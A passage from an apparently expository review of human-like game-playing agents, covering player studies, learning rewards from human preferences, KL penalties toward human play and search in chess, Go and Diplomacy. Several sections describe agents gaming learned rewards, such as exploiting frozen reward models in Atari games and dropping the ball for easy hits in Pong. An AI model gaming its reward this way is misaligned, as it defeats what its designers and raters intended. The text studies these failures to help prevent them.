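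Others complained that Allie blundered late in the game and paused for a long time when only one move made sense. The complaint about blunders is surprising because Allie predicted human moves more accurately towards the end of games. Perhaps many late moves are easy to predict, so average accuracy stays high despite an occasional terrible move, and opponents remember the terrible move. All the players also knew they were facing a program. One player, rated 2004, criticised Allie for trading pieces when it was already behind, then admitted that the same play would not have seemed suspicious in a normal game.

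### Are human-like opponents more enjoyable?

*Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (Hösch, Sestini and colleagues, 2026) describes a small study run at the games company Electronic Arts. In the game, two teams of two fight to hold a zone for eight seconds. The computer team has three versions. In the first, a language model reads a short description of the game about twice a second and gives each agent one of four jobs: go to the zone, fight, hold the zone or retreat to recover health. Separate policies trained by reinforcement learning handle the moving and shooting. The second version is a *behaviour tree*, which follows hand-written rules in a fixed order of priority, and the third is a single policy that has learned the whole game.

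Fifteen people played against all three teams. Nine chose the team with the language model as the most like competent human players, five chose the single policy and one chose the behaviour tree. But even the language model's team averaged only 2.8 for human-likeness on a five-point scale, slightly below the neutral score of 3, and the others scored lower.

That team also had the highest average rating for enjoyment, but it was the hardest to beat, winning 25.6 percent of its games against people, compared with 13.3 percent for the behaviour tree and 1.1 percent for the single policy. People may have enjoyed the closer contest, the more human-like play or both. One participant chose it as the most human-like partly because the games were close, so closer games may have raised its ratings for both enjoyment and human-likeness.

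The participants disagreed about which behaviour seemed human. Some thought the language model's team seemed human because it jumped around, while another took the same jumping for a sign of AI. Several noticed that the behaviour tree always retreated at the same level of health and found this mechanical, but others thought the language model's team seemed human because it picked up health. One player felt that the language model's team, unlike the others, didn't know at once where the zone was, although all three teams had that information from the start.

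The responses from 15 people suggest that the behaviour tree seemed less human than the two alternatives, but the sample is too small to show which of those two seemed more human. The 14 people who chose one of them split nine to five, and a split at least that uneven would happen about 42 percent of the time if each person had tossed a coin.

*Human-like AI in Strategy Games* (van Ham, 2025), a study at Delft University of Technology, measured how closely three computer opponents matched human playstyles. Van Ham wrote a turn-based game in which each player recruits units and tries to destroy the other's tower. One opponent followed fixed rules with some random choices. The other two used reinforcement learning, with separate layers for decisions such as strategy, recruitment and targets. None had learned from human games. Van Ham described each player's style by its balance of aggression,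 management and exploration. The two learning agents scored 0.6 and 0.9 on a measure of distance from human players' styles, and the rule-based opponent scored 3.0.

Each of the 27 people who finished the experiment played three games against a single type of opponent. Players' impressions of the opponent's intelligence and fairness predicted how human it seemed, and together accounted for about a third of the variation in the answers. Intelligence combined whether the opponent seemed strategic, challenging, adaptive and hard to predict. How close the opponent's style was to the human range did not predict how human it seemed.

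An opponent that attacks at nearly every chance may seem unfair to players, even when it follows the same rules they do. The rule-based opponent took 91 percent of its chances to attack enemy units, while people took 78 percent. Every opponent that a player rated as unfair had attacked more often than the human average, but so had many that were rated as fair.

Van Ham found no significant difference in engagement between the three opponents. Across all three, how human an opponent seemed accounted for only about 13 percent of the variation in engagement. Even this weak link is less certain than it looks, because the calculation seems to treat three games by the same person as independent results. One of the engagement questions also asked whether the game made the player "excited or angry", so a player angry about an unfair defeat would count as engaged.

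With about nine people per opponent, the experiment could have missed a small or moderate difference. There may have been one in continued play, since 89 percent of those who faced a learning agent finished the first game, compared with 72 percent of those who faced the rule-based opponent. That gap fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. Similarly, a human-like balance of aggression and exploration made no obvious difference, but it could have made a modest one.

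In all these studies, the same people also rated both human-likeness and enjoyment right after the same game. Someone in a good mood may give high marks for everything, so the two ratings could be correlated even if neither caused the other. A better test would use equally strong opponents that differ only in how human their play is, without telling players which is which. It would then record whether people come back to play the next week.

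### Liked partners and good scores

Studies of teammates have larger samples and address whether people simply like the partner that helps them score. In *Data-Efficient Human-Like Policies at the Group and Individual Levels*, Ogawa (2026) argues that the kind of human-likeness an agent needs depends on its role, and that a teammate's intentions should be easy to understand. Ogawa cites a 2021 experiment with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only limited hints. People scored about as well with a partner trained by reinforcement learning as with one that followed simple rules, but they found the trained partner unpredictable and preferred the rule-based one.

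*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) followed this up with 241 people and eight Hanabi programs. Each person played four games with one program and four with another, then rated each program on teamwork, trust and predictability. These ratings measure how people felt about a partner, which is related to enjoyment but not the same.

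The correlation between a team's score and its rating was 0.35. It fell to 0.20 without a program that played at random, so the score accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation in ratings. The relationship was this weak even though the researchers paid participants a dollar for each point of their average score, so people evidently may not much like a partner who helps them earn more.

Programs that more often discarded a card they knew to be playable got lower ratings. That mistake is rare, and its correlation with the ratings was only 0.20 when the random program was excluded. More varied play went with higher ratings, but no measure predicted them strongly. Some of the best-liked partners had learned by reinforcement learning, so learning by itself was not the problem in the 2021 experiment.

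Siu and colleagues had hoped to find measures that could serve as a training reward, so that people would not have to judge every game. They now doubt that a general-purpose reward for a well-liked partner exists, because nothing predicted people's preferences well even in a game as restricted as Hanabi. Designers may therefore have to learn what players like in a particular game by asking them to judge play in that game.

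## Learning a reward from human preferences

To turn people's judgements into a reward, designers show them examples of play, ask which is better, and train a neural network to predict the answers. The network's predictions serve as the agent's reward. Developers now train language models with a version of this method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces RLHF to experiments on Atari games in 2017.

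### From choices to rewards

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, ran the Atari experiments as a loop:

1. The agent plays, and the program cuts clips of one or two seconds from its games.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, calls them equal, or says that they can't be compared, in which case the program discards the pair.
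3. A neural network called the *reward model* learns to assign a reward to each step of play, so that the clips people prefer get higher totals.
4. The agent trains by ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise these predicted rewards, and its new games supply new clips.

The third step needs a formula that turns rewards into predicted choices. Write R̂(A) for the sum of the predicted rewards over clip A. The *Bradley–Terry model*, which statisticians have used since 1952, gives the probability that a person prefers A to B as

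$$\hat P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\hat R(A)}}{e^{\hat R(A)}+e^{\hat R(B)}}.$$

Suppose clip A has a total of 2 and clip B a total of 1. Since e² is about 7.39 and e¹ about 2.72, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72), or about 73 percent. Only the gap between the totals matters, so totals of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

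Training then adjusts the network to make this loss as small as possible:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{(A,B)} \big[\mu_A \ln \hat P(A\succ B) + \mu_B \ln \hat P(B\succ A)\big]$$

Here μ_A is 1 and μ_B is 0 if the person picked A, μ_A is 0 and μ_B is 1 if they picked B, and both are ½ if they called the clips equal. In the example, choosing A adds −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, to the loss. Choosing B adds about 1.31, so a surprising answer changes the network more than an expected one. If people pick A in 73 out of 100 such comparisons, a gap of 1 is right.

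People judge a whole clip, but the agent needs a reward at every step, so the network has to infer from many comparisons which moments made people prefer one clip to another. People also make mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten is random. This lowers the prediction in the example from 73 to 71 percent and keeps any prediction from reaching certainty. The researchers asked for comparisons instead of scores because people were more consistent when comparing.

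### Adding preferences to a reward for winning

Christiano and colleagues trained their agents on predicted rewards alone. A designer who also wants the agent to win can add the predicted reward to the task reward. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for an agent that has to reach a goal past obstacles. Before the agent trains, people compare two clips with the same start, goal and obstacles and record the reasons for their choice.

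With a weight λ on the preference reward, the agent maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R_{\text{win}} + \lambda \hat R\big].$$

The table below shows the effect of the weight in an invented game with three ways to play. A win is worth 1, and the preference return is the sum of the predicted rewards over a game.

| Way of playing | Chance of winning | Preference return | Total with λ = 0.02 | Total with λ = 0.2 | Total with λ = 1 |
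|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalling | 0.9 | −1 | **0.88** | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| Attacking | 0.7 | 2 | 0.74 | **1.10** | 2.70 |
| Showing off | 0.2 | 3 | 0.26 | 0.80 | **3.20** |

Attacking is the best policy only when λ is between about 0.07 and 0.5. Below that range the agent stalls, and above it the agent plays showy moves and usually loses.

The right weight also depends on the scale of the reward model's output. If a retrained model produces rewards twice as large, the same λ gives preferences twice the influence. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) rescaled the predicted rewards every 100,000 steps to keep their standard deviation at 0.05. They did this to stabilise training and had no win reward to balance, but a designer combining two rewards would need something similar to keep the balance from drifting.

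### A constant that comparisons leave open

Comparing clips of equal length can't determine whether an ordinary step should have a small positive or small negative reward. If two clips each last 10 steps and the network adds 0.2 to the reward for every step, both totals rise by 2. The difference between the totals stays the same, so the predicted preference does too.

In a game that can end early, this constant can change the best policy. Suppose an ordinary step is worth −0.1 and the winning step is worth 5. The agent can win on step 20 or prolong the game to the 200-step limit. Without discounting, the returns are as follows.

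| What the agent does | Return | Return with 0.2 added to every step |
|---|---|---|
| Wins on step 20 | 3.1 | 7.1 |
| Wins on step 200 | −14.9 | 25.1 |
| Stalls for 200 steps without winning | −20 | 20 |

Both versions of the reward fit people's choices equally well, but with the first the agent wins as soon as it can, while with the second it prolongs the game for 199 steps before winning. An extra reward for winning may not prevent this. If λ is 0.2 and an ordinary step is worth 0.1, 180 extra steps are worth 3.6, more than three times the value of a win.

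Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give a simpler case, a grid where the agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a goal. If the reward for each step is +1 instead, the best policy is to avoid the goal. They found that reward learning failed badly in these tasks unless they corrected for this constant shift in reward.

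The usual remedy is to normalise the predicted rewards by subtracting their average, so that the new average is zero. Suppose the recordings in the example consist of games won on step 50, with the unwanted 0.2 included. The average reward is then about 0.2, and subtracting it makes an ordinary step worth −0.1 again. But the result depends on what is in the recordings. Suppose instead that they contain the last 100 steps of a weak agent that has never won, made up of 98 ordinary steps at −0.1 and two crashes at −5. The average is −0.198, so normalising makes an ordinary step worth about 0.1 and creates the incentive to stall that it was supposed to remove.

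A safer remedy is to make every training episode the same length. When a game ends, another begins, and the agent keeps playing until it has taken 200 steps. The constant then adds 40 to every policy's return, so it can't change which policy is best. Winning every 20 steps gives a return of 31 without the constant and 71 with it, compared with −20 and 20 for stalling. Christiano and colleagues normalised the rewards and also hid the ends of games from the agent. The documentation for imitation, a software library for learning from human behaviour and preferences, gives another reason for fixed lengths. In some common test tasks that end on success or failure, an algorithm can succeed by learning only whether the reward is positive or negative. By default, the library blocks reward learning in tasks of varying length.

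Hiding the ends of games can also cause problems. In the submarine game Seaquest, Ibarz and colleagues replaced the end of a game with a small penalty. The agent never learned to surface, because staying down gave it extra time to shoot enemies, which was worth more than the penalty.

Comparing clips of unequal length would also help, since a constant added to the reward at each step changes the longer clip's total more. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that adding pairs of clips chosen to reduce the problem produced near-optimal behaviour more often.

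Knox and colleagues doubt that people judge a clip by the total reward collected during it, as the usual formula assumes. For example, one clip might show a car speeding towards a wall it hasn't hit yet, and another a car that escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the second car has lost any reward so far, so the usual formula favours the first clip, but most people would probably prefer the second. They replace the total with *regret*, which measures how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best available. If adding a constant to the reward at every step changes which actions are best, it also changes their regret, so comparisons can rule that constant out. In their tests, regret predicted people's choices better than total reward did, but the new formula assumes that raters can recognise good play.

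### The Atari experiments

Christiano and colleagues tried their method on seven Atari games without giving the agents the score as a reward. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each game and typically took three to five seconds per comparison. They made 5,500 comparisons per game, which took roughly five hours. The researchers also ran versions with *synthetic* labels, in which a program always picked the clip with the higher game score.

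With synthetic labels, the agents matched or came close to agents trained on the real score in BeamRider and Pong. They improved in Breakout and Space Invaders but never matched the agents trained on the score. Human labels usually worked about as well as synthetic ones or slightly worse. In Q\*bert the agent failed to clear the first level with human labels, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. In the racing game Enduro, human labels worked better than the score. An agent exploring at random rarely passes another car, so it learns little from the score, but the contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing.

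The method could also train a style of play that the game's score would not reward. Using about 1,300 comparisons, the researchers trained an Enduro agent to drive alongside other cars instead of overtaking them. It stayed almost exactly level with them for a substantial part of the game, though changes in the background disrupted this behavior.

These agents received new feedback throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all the comparisons at the start, the results were poor. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The researchers explain that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward, because the agent's play changed after the comparisons ended. An untrained Pong player loses many points and scores few, so early clips probably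 gave plenty of evidence about missing the ball and little about beating the opponent.

Ibarz and colleagues combined preferences with demonstrations by having their agent imitate an expert's recorded games before training it on a reward learned from comparisons. With about 1,000 comparisons, the agent beat imitation alone in seven of nine games, and it surpassed human performance in Pong and Enduro. All runs with so few comparisons used synthetic labels. The researchers tested human labels only with 3,400 or 6,800 comparisons, and these labels did clearly worse than synthetic ones in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

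### Hacks of a learned reward

To test their reward models, Ibarz and colleagues took the model from the most successful run in each game, froze it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though it had a finished reward model from the start, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In these games, the agent found behaviour that greatly increased the predicted reward while reducing the real score, and no new feedback corrected the frozen model.

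They suggest that imprecise timing is the cause. Their clips lasted 1.7 seconds, and a model can learn from a comparison that something good happened in a clip, but not exactly when. The predicted and real rewards usually agreed fairly well over 1,000 steps, but less well over 25. Suppose a model has learned to give a small reward when a character approaches a treasure, as well as one when the character picks it up. The early reward makes no difference for an agent that goes straight to the treasure. But another agent could repeatedly approach the treasure and back away, collecting the early reward each time, much as the CoastRunners boat returned to its targets.

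This is a harder test of a frozen model than the Pong experiment, because these models had guided an agent to a good result over a full training run, while the Pong model had learned only from early play. The new agent still found loopholes, presumably because it encountered situations that the old agent had avoided or never reached.

Other failures came from the human labels. In Pong and Breakout, people valued hitting the ball over scoring, so the agent sometimes did best by letting the ball go past and taking an easy hit when play restarted. In Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game full of traps, the rater marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score doesn't penalise death, and the agent became passive. The rater also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a particular direction. Ibarz and colleagues report that this trapped the agent in repetitive,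 fruitless behaviour instead of encouraging it to explore.

### Modern console games

Atari games have simple graphics and few controls. Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, applied preference learning to the team combat game Bleeding Edge. They used only the opening seconds, when each player crosses a small island to one of three jumppads that launch them onto the main map. People use all three. The aim was an agent that always used the one its designer wanted, and training went through several stages:

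1. The agent learned to imitate 9,875 hours of human play, working from screen images. It reached one of the jumppads in 56 percent of attempts.
2. It learned from 300 selected recordings, 100 for each jumppad. It now reached a jumppad 89 percent of the time and used the three more evenly.
3. The researchers recorded the agent's attempts and compared them in pairs. An attempt that reached the chosen jumppad beat one that reached another, which in turn beat one that reached none. Within each group, the faster attempt won.
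4. A reward model learned to predict these preferences, and the agent trained on its predictions for 9,600 attempts, about a day of play.

By the end, the agent consistently went to the left jumppad when that was the one chosen. The reward model started from the imitation agent's network, which already recognised the island, and needed only about 100 comparisons to predict more than 90 percent of preferences correctly. It gave one reward per attempt, rescaled to between 0 and 1, so the agent could not collect more by taking extra steps.

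The right jumppad was harder, and after a day of training the agent reached it only about 40 percent of the time. Players start at one of four points, and only 1 percent of the earlier attempts that reached the right jumppad began at the two points on the right-hand side. In half its games, therefore, the agent almost never did what the reward model would have rewarded. Preferences could teach it little in those games, because they mainly select among things an agent already does. Jelley and colleagues solved this by first having the agent imitate the best fifth of its recorded attempts, as ranked by the reward model.

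A program, rather than a person, made all of these comparisons using the rule in step 3. A designer who can state that rule could have used it directly as a reward. The experiment is good evidence that the method works from screen images in a modern game when the labels are perfect. Jelley and colleagues acknowledge that real designers would usually have to provide the feedback and might make errors. Those errors would matter more for something like sportsmanship, where people disagree, than for a choice of jumppad.

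*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) used preferences to choose between reward functions written as code. The instruction was to win races while obeying the usual rules of motorsport and being a good sport. A language model wrote ten reward functions, and the program trained agents on five of them. A second model, which can interpret video, compared every pair of agents, and the Bradley–Terry formula turned its choices into a ranking. A person then commented on the best agent, and the language model used the comments to write the next ten functions. Each run had four rounds.

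People who knew the game agreed with each other 79 percent of the time when judging from video alone. The video model's choices agreed with theirs almost as often, 74 percent of the time, but it also received numerical records of each race. With only the video, its agreement dropped to 63 percent.

Ma and colleagues ran the whole process ten times with comments from a person and ten times with comments from a language model. They counted an agent as valid if it spent no more time off the course or in contact with other cars than the worst of five GT Sophy agents.

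| Version | Valid agents | Agents that finished higher than GT Sophy on average |
|---|---|---|
| Ten reward functions a round, comments from a person | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward function a round, comments from a person | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Ten reward functions a round, comments from a language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Four comments from a person made a large difference, even though a model did all the comparing. But the validity test is a proxy, and an agent could pass it while constantly blocking other cars, as long as it didn't touch them or leave the course. One of the researchers wrote all the human comments, and a studio's designers might not do as well.

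*Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (2025) similarly uses a language model to adjust the weights in a game agent's reward, so that designers don't have to set them by hand through long trial and error. Neither project gives designers a finished tool. *Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found no existing system that lets designers shape the style of agents meant for a released game, and identifies how designers should give feedback during training as an open question.

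### Does continued feedback remove exploits?

Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the reward model, and concluded that keeping a person in the loop effectively prevents it in Atari games. An agent that finds a loophole uses it more and more, so the loophole starts to appear in the clips that raters see. Raters mark those clips down, which lowers the predicted reward, and the agent no longer benefits from the loophole. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) also recommends continued feedback for this reason, but says the method's greatest weakness may be uncertainty about whether better reward models can prevent such gaming in practice.

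The argument works only if raters see the exploit, and they see very little of what an agent does. In Ibarz and colleagues' fullest labelling schedule, comparisons became rarer as training went on. By the end, the schedule provided roughly five comparisons for every 100,000 steps, or about 17 seconds of footage from nearly two hours of play. An exploit that takes up 1 percent of the agent's time has only about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in that footage. Many exploits this rare do little harm, but a single press of the pause button at the end of a losing game could decide the result.

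Raters also can't detect some exploits, such as the boat's circling in CoastRunners, from short clips, however many they watch. Longer clips would help, and Christiano and colleagues found that each one was more informative, but they take longer to watch. Designers could instead show raters a summary of the whole game, such as a map of the boat's route, if they can guess which summary would reveal the problem.

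A rater who sees an exploit may not recognise it. The contractors in the 2018 experiments had no background in reinforcement learning, and between 5 and 10 percent of their labels were mistakes. These mistakes made little difference in most games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. The errors in Pong and Breakout were more systematic, since people really did prefer clips in which the agent hit the ball. Feedback continued throughout those runs, so freezing the reward model can't have been the cause. Ibarz and colleagues call this a misaligned reward model rather than persistent hacking, but an agent that drops the ball to earn an easy hit is still hacking its reward. More feedback can reduce such errors, and in Pong the agent's score improved significantly with more human labels.

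Raters can also make the opposite mistake and mark down good play because it looks odd. A rater comparing clips might well have taught AlphaGo not to play its famous move against Lee Sedol. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* proposes that other agents help people judge difficult cases, for example by summarising what happened. It leaves open whether the helpers' mistakes would build up from one generation of agents to the next.

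Even good raters may give feedback too slowly. In the Atari experiments, people labelled new clips about every six hours, during which the agent took some 1.2 million steps. Ibarz and colleagues sometimes saw the real score drop temporarily as the predicted reward rose, particularly when the labels contained errors. Such a drop is harmless in a simulation but would do harm if the agent were learning from matches against paying customers, because raters can respond to an exploit only after the agent has used it on someone.

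Repeated rounds of feedback seem to have diminishing returns. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated these rounds, using a fixed "gold-standard" reward in place of people's preferences. With each new round of labels, the agents gained less from errors in the reward model, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and never eliminated the problem. Automated raters could label far more clips than people can, but when a language model's comments replaced the person's in Gran Turismo, only three of ten agents were valid, and Ma and colleagues found that performance tended to become erratic without human guidance.

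Feedback must eventually stop, at the latest when a studio releases the game. If training stops at the same time, the agent can't learn to exploit new loopholes in the reward model. But *Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that games change daily during development, so studios have to keep adapting their agents. Reusing a saved reward model to train a new agent after each change could lead to reward hacking. Ibarz and colleagues saw their worst reward hacking when they trained new agents with a saved reward model, even though the games had not changed.

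## Keeping the agent close to a human policy

Designers can also learn what behavior they want from recordings of people's games. Popular games have huge numbers of these recordings, and nobody has to rate them. An agent can copy the people in the recordings, or it can pursue its own reward with a penalty for playing in ways that people don't.

### Copying people's moves

*AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), a study of learning from recorded games of StarCraft II, gives the usual loss for *behavioural cloning*, which trains a policy to predict people's recorded actions:

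$$\text{loss} = -\sum_t \ln \hat\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here s_t is the situation at step t, a_t is what the person did, and π̂ is the probability the clone gave to that action. A probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and 0.01 adds 4.6. If 70 of 100 players castle in a given chess position, the loss is lowest when the clone gives castling a probability of 0.7. The clone learns without a reward and without playing the game.

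An agent trained only to imitate strong players is usually weaker than they are. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) describe an example in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. DeepMind's AlphaStar first learned to imitate 971,000 games by players rated above 3,500, then 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200. After this training, it earned an average rating of about 3,700 against people online, which was higher than 84 percent of players but far below the 6,200-rated players it had imitated last.

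One reason is that strong players plan ahead, and a clone has to guess the result of their planning from the position alone. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) point to the Maia chess programs in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. Versions of Maia trained on stronger players are stronger, but by much less than the difference between the players. The strongest version, which copies players rated 1900 to 1999, plays below that level except in the fastest games, when people have little time to plan ahead.

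Small errors also add up. A clone that makes a mistake on one move in a hundred has a 63 percent chance of making at least one mistake in a hundred moves. A mistake may put it in a position that people rarely reach, where it had few recordings to learn from and is more likely to make another.

A clone also has to infer what a player was trying to do. A Minecraft player who walks past a tree may be heading for a cave, but the clone's only input is the screen. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) trained a clone on about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos. The clone made 0.19 crafting tables an hour, while the players the researchers hired made 5.44.

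A program that imitates people sometimes plays better than they do, because always picking the most common move leaves out individual mistakes. The weakest Maia programs seem to outplay the people they imitate when they play this way. Learning from better games also helps. AlphaStar's extra training on the 16,000 games raised its win rate against the game's built-in Elite opponent from 87 to 96 percent. But discarding weaker games leaves less to learn from, so AlphaStar learned from the larger set first. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025) concludes that imitation makes agents more human-like, but that the quality of the demonstrations often limits how well the agents perform.

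### A penalty for departing from human play

To get an agent that is stronger than a clone but still plays somewhat like a person, designers can freeze the clone and use it as an *anchor policy*, written τ. The agent then maximises its reward minus a penalty for departing from the anchor.

The usual measure of departure is the *KL divergence*:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

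Suppose people choose among three moves with probabilities 0.70, 0.299 and 0.001. An agent that uses the same probabilities has a divergence of zero. One that always plays the most common move has a divergence of ln(1/0.70), or 0.36, and one that always plays the rarest has a divergence of ln(1/0.001), or 6.9. The order of the two policies matters because KL(π‖τ) is large when the agent makes moves that people avoid, whereas KL(τ‖π) is large when the agent rarely makes moves that people make.

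With a weight λ on the penalty, the agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{reward}] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau).$$

This λ has the same role as β in the combined objective.

For a single move, a short derivation gives the best policy exactly. Write Q(a) for the value of move a, such as the chance of winning after it. The agent maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) - \lambda\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}.$$

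Since Q(a) equals λ ln e^{Q(a)/λ}, the two sums combine into one:

$$-\lambda\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}}$$

The quantities τ(a)e^{Q(a)/λ} don't add up to 1, but dividing each by their total, Z, turns them into a policy:

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}}{Z}$$

The objective then becomes

$$\lambda\ln Z - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The agent can't change λ ln Z. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the agent's policy is the same as π\*, so the agent does best by playing π\*. It gets π\* by multiplying the human probability of each move by exp(value/λ) and rescaling the results to add up to 1. In a longer game the same formula applies at each step, as long as the value of a move includes the penalties the agent will incur later.

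### A rare move that nearly always wins

Suppose the three moves lead to wins with probabilities 0.50, 0.55 and 0.95, and the third is an exploit that one player in a thousand uses. With λ at 0.1, the formula gives these weights:

$$0.70\,e^{5} \approx 103.9 \qquad 0.299\,e^{5.5} \approx 73.2 \qquad 0.001\,e^{9.5} \approx 13.4$$

The total is about 190.4, so the agent plays the exploit 13.4/190.4 of the time, or 7 percent. The table shows the results for three values of λ.

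| Policy | Common move | Second move | Exploit | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 29.9% | 0.1% | 0.52 |
| λ = 0.2 | 64% | 35% | 0.9% | 0.52 |
| λ = 0.1 | 55% | 38% | 7% | 0.55 |
| λ = 0.05 | 7% | 8% | 84% | 0.88 |

The agent still usually plays like a person when λ is halved from 0.2 to 0.1, but at 0.05 it uses the exploit in most games. A designer who lowers the weight in steps, hoping for a few more wins, could easily go from acceptable play to frequent exploitation in one step.

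The formula also shows how much an exploit has to gain before it takes over. The agent plays two moves equally often when the difference in their values is

$$\lambda \ln\frac{\tau(\text{common move})}{\tau(\text{rare move})}.$$

People play the common move 700 times as often as the exploit, and ln 700 is about 6.55. The exploit's advantage is 0.45, so it overtakes the common move when λ falls below 0.45/6.55, or about 0.07. If people used the exploit only once in a million games, the logarithm would be about 13.5 and the threshold about 0.03. So making the exploit a thousand times rarer roughly halves the weight needed to keep it from overtaking the common move.

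The penalty depends only on how often people make a move, not on why they avoid it. A brilliant move that nobody has thought of is penalized as heavily as an equally rare exploit, so a penalty that keeps the agent from using the exploit would also discourage a move like AlphaGo's against Lee Sedol.

### Search that starts from human moves

Programs such as AlphaGo Zero choose their moves with *Monte Carlo tree search*. The program explores one continuation at a time, and at each position along the way it follows the move with the highest value of

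$$Q(a) + c\,\tau(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}.$$

N is the number of continuations the program has explored from that position, n(a) is the number that began with move a, and Q(a) is the average value the program found for them. The probability τ(a), called the *prior*, comes from a neural network. The second term steers the search towards moves with a high prior, and shrinks for each move as the program explores it more. After searching, the program picks each move with a probability proportional to how often it explored that move.

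The formula contains no KL divergence, and its inventors did not derive it from one. But Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, proved that the resulting policy approximately maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) - \lambda_N\,\mathrm{KL}(\tau\,\|\,\pi), \qquad \lambda_N = \frac{c\sqrt{N}}{|A|+N},$$

where |A| is the number of legal moves. If the network is a clone of human players, the search is therefore anchored to human play. A larger c strengthens the anchor and a longer search weakens it. Once N is much larger than the number of legal moves, exploring four times as many continuations halves λ_N.

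The two policies in the divergence are in the opposite order here, and Grill and colleagues give a different solution, π(a) = λ_N τ(a)/(α − Q(a)), with α chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. In the three-move example, at a weight of 0.1, the agent plays the exploit 77 percent of the time instead of 7 percent, because it can avoid most of this penalty by still playing the two common moves occasionally.

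In practice a short search may never find the exploit. With c at 2, the second term for a move with a prior of 0.001 is only about 0.014 after 50 continuations. Unless the program starts with a high estimate for untried moves, it will keep exploring the common ones, though a longer search removes this protection.

Jacob and colleagues used clones as priors in chess and Go and explored 50 continuations per move. The table gives the percentage of human moves each program predicted correctly for several values of c.

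| Players | Clone alone | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 47.4 |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 50.1 |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 57.1 |

The best settings predicted human play better than the clone did and also made the program much stronger. With some of the settings that improved prediction, the program won more than 90 percent of its games against the clone. Strength and human-likeness rose together because strong players calculate, which the clone could not do. Search helped most in predicting the strongest chess players, who presumably calculate the most.

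The improvement in prediction is small, at most about one move in ninety, but it reverses an earlier finding that search makes chess programs worse at predicting people. That finding came from using a standard chess engine's settings, which anchor the search less tightly. With the weakest anchor in the table, prediction was worse than the clone's. Jacob and colleagues did not test the programs against people, but Allie later used a similar search and matched the strength of its human opponents in thousands of games.

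### Diplomacy

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an agent that reaches equilibrium through self-play is hard to beat, whatever its opponent does. This no longer holds when players have to cooperate, because an agent trained only with copies of itself may have learned conventions that people don't share.

Diplomacy is a hard test of this. Seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe, and the first to control 18 of the 34 supply centres wins. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. One player's unit can support another player's attack, and almost nobody wins without such help. In the *no-press* version the players can't talk, so they must infer one another's intentions from the moves.

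Tree search of the usual kind doesn't work when players move simultaneously, so Jacob and colleagues developed a method called *piKL*. On each turn it works as follows:

1. A clone proposes up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player.
2. The program simulates many rounds of choosing among them. In each round, every simulated player favours orders that the clone considers likely and that have done well against the others' choices so far. The weight λ sets the balance.
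3. The program averages each player's choices over the rounds and draws its own orders from its average.

With λ at 0.1, piKL predicted people's orders about as well as the clone did and scored 1.4 times as much in games against six copies of the clone. With λ at 0.001, it scored higher and predicted people better than search without an anchor. A light anchor therefore made the program stronger, but it could not do so in a game where the best play doesn't depend on how others behave.

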